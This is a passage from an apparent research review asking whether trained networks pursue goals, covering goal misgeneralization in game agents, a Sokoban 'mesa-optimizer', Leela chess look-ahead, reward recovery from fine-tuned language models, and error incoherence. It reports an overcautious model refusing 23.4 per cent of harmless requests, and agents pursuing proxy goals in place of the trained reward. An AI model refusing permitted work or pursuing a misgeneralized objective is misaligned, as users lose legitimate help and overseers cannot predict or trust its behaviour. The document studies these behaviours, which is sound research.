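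Their last variation puts two mice in the grid, each reacting to the other's choice. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the standard calculation fails. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Part of the difficulty comes from how the example is set up. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and if the second mouse follows a fixed policy, the analyst can treat it as part of the environment. The objection does apply when the second mouse learns, because the analyst then has to know how it would adapt in order to calculate what the first would earn under a different policy. This makes MEG hard or impossible to compute for networks that interact with people or with other networks that learn, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that it may be intractable even for one agent in a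 complex environment.

Looking inside the network doesn't avoid these problems, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to recognize from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because sorting data points into two classes is hardly a goal and raw weights are a difficult input for a classifier. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifier's own biases.

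Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. The mouse that always turns left supports this conclusion, since it scores 0.69 or zero depending on which variables are used. They still see some use for the measures, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and to study agents in realistic simulations without first deciding what goals the agents have.

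Such simulations could also help choose between sets of variables. Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is always relative to a frame, suggest judging frames by how well they predict or explain. For the mouse that always turns left, a reward for turning left and a reward for being in the left-hand square both score 0.69. If the mouse starts facing the other way, the two rewards predict opposite moves, so at most one will still be correct.

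## What do tests on small trained agents show?

Several research groups have trained small networks to play simple games, then changed the games to see which reward, if any, still predicted the networks' moves. They know the training reward because they wrote it. They can also generate as many new levels as they like, and read and edit every number inside the network.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, worth 10 points, was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

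An analyst who applied IRL to the training levels alone could not have predicted this. In those levels the agent gets the coin if and only if it reaches the end, so any given run earns the same total whether the reward is 10 for the coin, 10 for the end, or 5 for each. Bayesian IRL would leave the analyst's prior odds among these three rewards unchanged, and a method that penalizes squared weights would choose 5 for each.

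Levels with a moved coin help distinguish these rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. If the baseline shows how often an agent reaches the coin by accident, maximum entropy IRL would put a weight of about 0.15 on the coin. For an agent that got the coin in 95 per cent of levels, the weight would be about 2.7. Even 0.15 may be too high, because the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

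Varying the coin's position during training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

After the coin is moved, the original agent's behaviour still fits both a reward for moving right and a reward for touching the wall, because the wall is at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits the first reward but not the second. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, so the actor and critic fitted different rewards.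 An analyst who inferred the objective from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The CoinRun agent's behaviour in the permeable-wall test fits a reward for moving right, but it also fits a habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy has learned the wrong goal only if its behaviour in the new levels fits the agent description better than the device description in the Bayesian test. They checked this definition in a gridworld, where a lower score means a better fit. A path to the goal's old position scored 14.1 nats as an agent and 30 as a device, which gives odds of about 8 million to 1 for an agent. The device description was the better fit for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, with 69 nats as a device and 72 as an agent. They did not run the test on CoinRun, and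 they note that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. It therefore remains open whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or a habit.

Another of their agents looks more like a collection of habits. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A reward for keys would explain that, but the agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which were shown in an inventory display in the corner of the screen. This suggests that it tends to move towards anything that looks like a key, although an agent that maximized a reward for keys and treated the displayed keys as uncollected would do the same.

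### Devaluation tests

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether an animal is pursuing an outcome or repeating a habit. As *Predictive representations* (2024) describes it, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. The rat should stop unless it is pressing from habit. Animals with a lot of training often continue, according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023).

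*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of this test for AI agents. After training, the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Nobody seems to have published such a test on the game-playing networks discussed here, and the result would be hard to interpret. These networks don't understand instructions, so the experimenter would have to resume training, perhaps by placing the CoinRun agent at the end of the level and taking away points whenever it touched the wall. A rat can combine what it learns about the food with what it knows about the lever, but a policy-gradient update would change the agent's moves near the wall and affect its other moves only to the extent that they depend on the same weights. If the agent still ran to the right when placed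 at the start of the level, that might show only that the new training hadn't changed its moves there.

The paper also warns that an agent's behaviour in a devaluation test reveals very little about how it chooses its actions, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people, whose actions may come from a habit, a goal or both. To tell habits from goals in a network, researchers have to look inside it.

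### A maze network with two targets

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. Mazes test goal pursuit better than CoinRun does, because reaching a target often requires moving away from it first. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

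Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, using the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one.

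A single reward could also produce choices that depend on context. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the corner is worth 1.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. A maximizer that could get only one of them would go to the cheese whenever it was at least four steps nearer than the corner. Its choice would depend only on the number of steps to each, but the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also helped to predict the network's choice, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit. The number of steps to the corner should affect the maximizer's choice as much as the number to the cheese, but on its own, the number of steps to the corner predicted the network's choice no better than always guessing "cheese".

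This evidence against a single reward is suggestive but weak. Removing the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, a shorter straight-line distance made the cheese more attractive in nine, had no effect in three and made it less attractive in one.

Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the position of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called *channels*. They found by eye 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, they replaced their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere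 else, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. Raising one number out of 32,768 often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average per-step probability of taking the direct route to the target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach by any of these methods.

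In another experiment, they recorded how the network's activations in a maze differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the network there, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If each difference controlled how much the network valued a target, we would expect both adding and subtracting it to change the network's behavior. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have affected the network's perception of the maze without changing its goals.

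These experiments show that the network represents the position of a target and that this representation guides its moves. They don't establish the mechanism claim, because a network with only a habit of moving towards cheese would also have to represent where the cheese is. To support the mechanism claim, researchers would have to show that the network computes where its moves lead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

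The best evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a type of network from 2019 that repeats its internal calculation three times before each move. Its training is *model-free*, meaning the network isn't given a model of the game or a search procedure.

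In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the network were still computing them.

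To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the activations so that the probes would decode the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the level by that route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained probes.

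| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard levels. Edits redirected a box in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 82.5 per cent when success in at least one alternative direction was enough, leaving out pushes that would obviously trap the box. Edits to the agent's own route had much less effect, so on these levels the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

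The agent also often walks in circles early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. If the reward depends only on the board, an IRL method would have to treat the circling as a mistake or as rewarding in itself. The better explanation is that circling gives the agent time to plan. Its plans improved faster during the circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. An analyst who left the unfinished plan out of the state would therefore infer the wrong reward from sensible behaviour.

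Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the planning procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels store paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box there will go down. The network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

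Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The description seems fair if the goal is to get boxes onto targets, because the network picks pushes by working out paths that end there. Among these agents, this network is the clearest support for the mechanism claim. Its represented goal still differs from the training reward, which includes a penalty for every step, because a path's values don't fall as it gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path connects to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A reward with a penalty per step predicts the network's usual route, although the network doesn't compute that penalty when it chooses.

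In the 2024 work, the researchers also tested how far the network's plans generalize. They replaced its output stage so that it could play on larger boards, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions. The goal of putting boxes on targets therefore explains some successes far outside training, but anyone who expected the network to reach that goal on these levels would usually be wrong.

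### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead when it chooses a move without the search. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the network's activations from the changed position into the original one, square by square.

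Changing the activations at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. A probe identified that second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

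Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that probably require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network considers alternative lines and represents moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

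A habit can also override planning in the same network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of Leela's network would choose. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

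The later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to lower the weight on threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. It also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit may do more than let the network act on a plan it had already worked out. Even so, the result is good evidence that the weight on safety was overriding look-ahead.

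The training objective does not explain the override. Developers train the network to imitate the results of Leela's search, and on these puzzles the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. When estimating who would win, the network also rated the winning move above the move it chose in 97 per cent of cases. As in CoinRun, a reward inferred from the network's evaluations would have predicted the wrong action.

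Planning and context-bound habits can therefore coexist in one network. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) proposes a model of behaviour in which habitual and goal-directed actions share the same learned motor skills. Leela's caution might still be part of a coherent objective, such as a reward for winning plus a smaller one for safe positions. If so, the network should accept sacrifices that greatly improve its chance of winning and decline those that gain little. An analyst could fit the weights of the two rewards on some puzzles and test them on others.

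## Do rewards recovered from trained networks predict new behaviour?

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, mostly to find out what fine-tuning has taught a model to favour. They have recovered rewards that resemble the training reward and can be used to train other models. Most of the studies discussed here assume that the model has a reward, and none shows that the recovered reward predicts new behaviour better than a description of the model's habits would. A good fit is weak evidence in these studies, because a simple formula gives every fine-tuned model a reward that fits it perfectly.

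### A reward for every fine-tuned model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, then train a language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

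π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers. The rest is the *log-ratio reward*. Rafailov and colleagues use it to train a model directly on people's comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

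An analyst can also start from a finished model and define its reward as the log-ratio. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the reward is log 1.6, or 0.47, for "yes" and log 0.4, or −0.92, for "no". Putting these rewards into the solution returns the fine-tuned model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. The same calculation works even if the developers trained the model on contradictory rewards or added random noise to its weights, as long as both models give every answer some probability. The identity is closely related to the theorem that some reward fits any policy, and it is equally uninformative about goals.

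The reward also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had said "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the rewards would be −0.12 for "yes" and 0.69 for "no", even though the fine-tuned model still says "yes" 80 per cent of the time. The log-ratio describes how fine-tuning changed the model, so the answer with the higher reward may not be the one the model usually gives.

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) extend the identity to tasks with many steps. They train a network to copy a demonstrator, then use the log-ratio of this clone to a prior policy as a "coherent reward" for further training. They design the clone to fall back on the prior in unfamiliar states, so every action there has a reward of zero. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to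 improve a large robot-control model, which then succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on five of six simulated tasks. The reward is clearly useful for training, but in an unfamiliar state it can only encourage the robot to return to familiar ones, so it is little help in predicting what the demonstrator would do there.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is equivalent to a form of IRL, and conclude that the model learns a reward that explains the examples. They calculate the reward for each token as the log-ratio of the finished model's probability to a half-trained version's. When they changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in one arithmetic answer, the wrong digit received a low reward. Training the model further on these rewards improved its results on instruction-following tests. The log-ratio evidently contains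 information about which tokens are correct, but that doesn't show the model was pursuing the reward, since the same log-ratio can be calculated for any model trained to copy text.

To learn more than this, an analyst has to restrict the reward, fit it to some of the model's answers and test it on others. The log-ratio gives the best score that any reward could achieve. Suppose the analyst sees one "yes" or "no" from the original model in the first example and one from the fine-tuned model, and uses a reward to guess which is which. The answers differ half the time, and in four out of five of those cases the "yes" comes from the fine-tuned model. When the answers match, the analyst can only toss a coin. Even a perfect reward is therefore right only 65 per cent of the time, so a score like 75 per cent on another test means little unless we know the best possible score for that test.

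### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they could compare the reward they recovered with a known one. They used a margin method to fit a new reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model. The new reward was a linear function of the original model's internal activations.

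The recovered rewards matched human toxicity labels on 84.15 per cent of test comments for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one, slightly more than the training reward did. A perfect copy of the training reward would therefore have scored lower, so this test doesn't measure how well a reward matches what the model learned. The test also doesn't use the model's own choices.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards were about equally good at classifying comments but gave different weight to punishing toxic text and rewarding harmless text. The researchers regard this ambiguity as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But all 60 rewards came from a single run, so we can't tell from them whether independent fits would agree.

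The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text was 12.38 per cent before RLHF, 6.71 per cent after RLHF with the true reward and 6.15 per cent after RLHF with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.65, 22.16 and 22.29 per cent. The second comparison is a weak test because the original training had hardly changed the model.

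The closest thing to a control was a test of the method on a badly trained 70-million-parameter model. The recovered reward was right about half the time, no better than chance, and training on it increased toxicity. So the method doesn't find a toxicity reward in every model. But it still returned a reward, and an analyst without toxicity labels could have taken it for the model's objective.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They prove that the stricter requirements this creates leave fewer possible rewards. Any added requirement would do that, whether or not it reflects what the model optimizes for.

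Patel and colleagues fitted rewards to text that models had generated and tested them on 10,000 comments written by people. Their method classified 82.5 per cent of the comments correctly, compared with 77.0 per cent for standard maximum entropy IRL. This is a real test on new text, but it again measures agreement with toxicity labels. They also measured the distance between each recovered reward and the training reward, which is zero if the two differ only in scale and by a constant. They write that the best classifier came closest to the training reward, but their own table puts it at a distance of 0.82, further than standard maximum entropy IRL at 0.71. When they retrained a model, toxicity fell to about 6 per cent with their reward, 9 per cent with a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent with the true one.

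### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) use Bayesian IRL to address the ambiguity. They pair a fine-tuned model's answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt, and assume that the fine-tuned model's answer has the higher reward with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is again a weighted sum of internal features, and they infer a probability distribution over the weights.

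For toxicity, the average reward ranked the fine-tuned model's answer higher in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so the rewards capture part of what fine-tuning changed. Both models are available, so the analyst could calculate the log-ratio for the same pairs to find out how large that part is.

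Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next. They interpret the steady narrowing of the distribution as evidence that ambiguity is decreasing, and say that widening would be a warning that the reward is misspecified. In their model, however, the distribution can't widen if the fit in each round is accurate. The variance σ² of each weight changes according to

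1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + α² Σ d² · E[p(1 − p)]

Here d is the difference between the two answers on the given feature, p is the probability that the fine-tuned model's answer has the higher reward, and α is a fixed scale. The added sum is never negative, so the variance falls or stays the same whatever the answers contain. This would be true even if someone had randomly mislabelled which model wrote each answer, so a fall in variance is not evidence that the model has a reward.

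Retraining exposed a serious fault that the ranking score did not show. A reward from one round of data ranked 76.0 per cent of pairs correctly, about the same as the 75.2 per cent for a reward from five rounds. But when Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the first-round reward, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds gave fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

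The method's uncertainty about the reward, measured as variance, also rises with the text's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). This could help an auditor decide when not to trust a reward, but the correlation follows largely from the formula. The variance of a weighted sum grows with the squares of the features, so unusual text gets a high variance whether the reward is right or wrong.

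### Larger models and known rewards

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the log-ratio identity. They sample one answer from a fine-tuned model and four from the original, and train a separate network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer. The network's score is the recovered reward. Because the score can depend on both the prompt and the answer, this method allows a much wider class of rewards than the toxicity studies did.

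They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of comparisons between answers. Because the recovered reward came only from the models' answers, this agreement is meaningful evidence that fine-tuning changed the model roughly as one would expect from the training reward. Some of the agreement could arise because many reward models give high scores to the same kinds of answers. The researchers could check this by comparing each recovered reward with the four rewards not used to train that model.

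Beigi and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind would determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They claim only to recover a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds, and the correlations with the true reward varied little. If two rewards each have an ordinary correlation of 0.89 with a third, they must correlate with each other by at least 0.58, so the separate fits agreed at least moderately on the test answers.

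They then trained the original model on the recovered reward and compared the result with copies of the fine-tuned model made by simpler methods. GPT-4 compared each copy's answers with the fine-tuned model's to determine the win rate, so 50 per cent means the two were equally good.

| Model | KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the answers | 0.0442 | 38.5% |
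| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.018 | 49.6% |

The recovered reward clearly did better than imitation, but it closed only about half of the original gap in KL divergence. A judge can rate two models equally even when they give different answers, so the divergence is a better measure of whether training reproduced the behaviour. Direct preference optimization, which learned to favour the fine-tuned model's answers over the original's without a separate reward network, came closer still. Beigi and colleagues expected this, but they prefer a separate reward because they can break it into parts.

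The features of the recovered reward look rather like a list of habits. In a model trained to favour long answers, the researchers found 22 features linked to that preference, including needless elaboration, repetition and unnecessary caveats. In an overcautious model, they found 19, such as stock refusals and hedging. Training against such features reduced the overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The features are therefore useful for changing behaviour, but penalizing refusal phrases should reduce refusals whether they come from an objective or a habit.

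The recovered reward isn't very compact either. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.78 when the reward network had 24 million parameters and 0.85 when it had 46 million, and it levelled off at 0.89 with 98 million. The true rewards were themselves large networks, so a complicated recovered reward may be accurate, but it is less useful to someone who wants a short description for predicting the model's answers.

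### A compact utility for polite answers

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fit a much smaller reward. A speaker privately rates someone's cake from one to five stars, then chooses one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". In the model, the speaker soft-optimizes a weighted sum of three things: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

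This model has five fitted parameters, while a table of choices for every rating would have 35 independent probabilities. Murthy and colleagues used separate yes-or-no questions to measure which descriptions the language models labelled as true of each rating. On held-out answers from models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the fitted model's mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 when its parameters were chosen at random.

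The experiment comes close to testing the prediction claim, since it uses a compact utility and held-out answers, but random parameters are a weak comparison. A table of how often each model chose each description might predict the held-out answers better, because those answers came from the same combinations of model, wording and instructions as the fitted ones. The weights also changed when the researchers told the models to be informative or kind, so the instruction has to be an input to the utility. The best test would be to fit the weights on some social situations and predict choices in different ones, such as declining an invitation.

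### What a successful recovery would require

A scripted system shows why several tests are necessary. Suppose a developer adds rules that make a customer-service model apologize when a message mentions a refund and tell a joke when a message mentions a holiday. The original model does neither. An analyst collects messages of both kinds and, as in the toxicity studies, considers only rewards that depend on the answer alone. The best reward gives points for apologies and jokes, and it always scores the scripted model's answer above the original's. But a model trained on this reward will also tell jokes to people who want refunds.

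If the reward can depend on the message, as in IR3, it can encode the two rules, and retraining on it will reproduce the script. To distinguish the scripted model from one whose objective is to placate customers, the analyst needs to test an unfamiliar message, such as a complaint about a late parcel. A model with that objective should apologize, while the scripted model will give no special response.

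Four kinds of evidence together would make a good case for the prediction claim:

- **New kinds of prompt.** A reward fitted on some kinds of prompt predicts the model's answers on others better than a cloned policy fitted to the same data.
- **Agreement between fits.** Rewards fitted separately, on different data and from different starting points, rank answers to new prompts in nearly the same way.
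- **Retraining.** A model trained on the recovered reward behaves like the original in each kind of situation, including unfamiliar ones.
- **A scripted control.** The same procedure does clearly worse on a system that its designers built from unrelated rules.

The four studies of recovered rewards provide only some of this evidence:

| Study | New prompts, against a clone | Separate fits | Retraining | Scripted control |
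|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | No; scored on toxicity labels | Snapshots of one run | Similar toxicity | No, but one badly trained model |
| Patel and colleagues | New text, scored on toxicity labels | Similar scores across seeds | 6% toxic, against 4% with the true reward | No |
| Bou and colleagues | No | Width of one distribution | Similar toxicity after the first round | No |
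| Beigi and colleagues | Clones, but no new kinds of prompt | Similar scores across seeds | About half the KL gap closed | No |

All four studies began with models that the researchers had trained on a known reward. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can find an existing reward, but it doesn't show what the method does when there is none. The badly trained model is only a partial substitute for a model with no reward to find, because its training also used a reward. In its review of work on auditing objectives, *LocusRL* (October 2026) still cited *The Alignment Auditor* and *IR3* for inferring a reward from a language model's answers.

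An analyst could write the rules for a scripted control in an afternoon and run the existing code on the results. Comparing goals with habits on equal terms is harder, because a reward network and a cloned policy may differ in size and in how well they train. Writing both as programs could make the comparison fairer. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward as readable code that fits a set of demonstrations, while ROTE (Jha and colleagues) writes short scripts that describe behaviour directly. An analyst could give both methods the same recordings of a trained network, limit them to programs of the same length, and see which predicts more of the network's actions in a new environment.

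## Do language models behave as if they had one objective?

The studies of recovered rewards all used models with a known training reward. For most language models, an analyst doesn't know whether a single objective exists, so it makes sense to look for signs of one first. A model with one objective should choose consistently when nothing relevant has changed, and should change its behaviour when it learns that different behaviour now serves the objective. Language models often fail the first test, but some pass the second in certain settings.

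### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail by consistently going for the wrong outcome or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

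error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Both sums are taken over a set of tasks. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is correct and all its error comes from variation around that average.

On coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's program passed. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1, and a model whose programs pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time averages 0.8. The squared bias is then 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. These add up to an error of 0.20, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is 0.8. For a single test with pass rate p, it is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to p.

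For multiple-choice questions, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The "average answer" is calculated by averaging each option's log-probability across attempts, converting the averages back to probabilities, and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose there are two options, and the model assigns the correct one a probability of 90 per cent in half its attempts and 10 per cent in the other half. Its average answer is 50:50, the bias term is 0.69, the variance term is 0.51, and the error-incoherence is 0.42.

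Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. When the researchers sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting.

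Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so this could be an effect of difficulty. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median for that task had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that long reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than short reasoning can. The pattern might then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

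Unlike reasoning that happened to run long, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it. For o4-mini on science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as expected if the answers scatter randomly around a stable average.

### Why random errors don't rule out a reward

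Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. This conclusion is only about failures, and a policy can fail inconsistently even when a reward describes it very well. We can see this by applying the squared-error version of the measure to mice that choose between left and right, counting each position of the cheese as one task.

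| Mouse | Average error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always turns left | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two mice are exactly soft-optimal for a reward on cheese, yet they have the highest incoherence scores. The mouse that always turns left scores zero because it makes the same mistake whenever the cheese is on the right, even though no reward on cheese predicts its moves better than chance. A contextual heuristic that always responds to its trigger in the same way will also look perfectly coherent.

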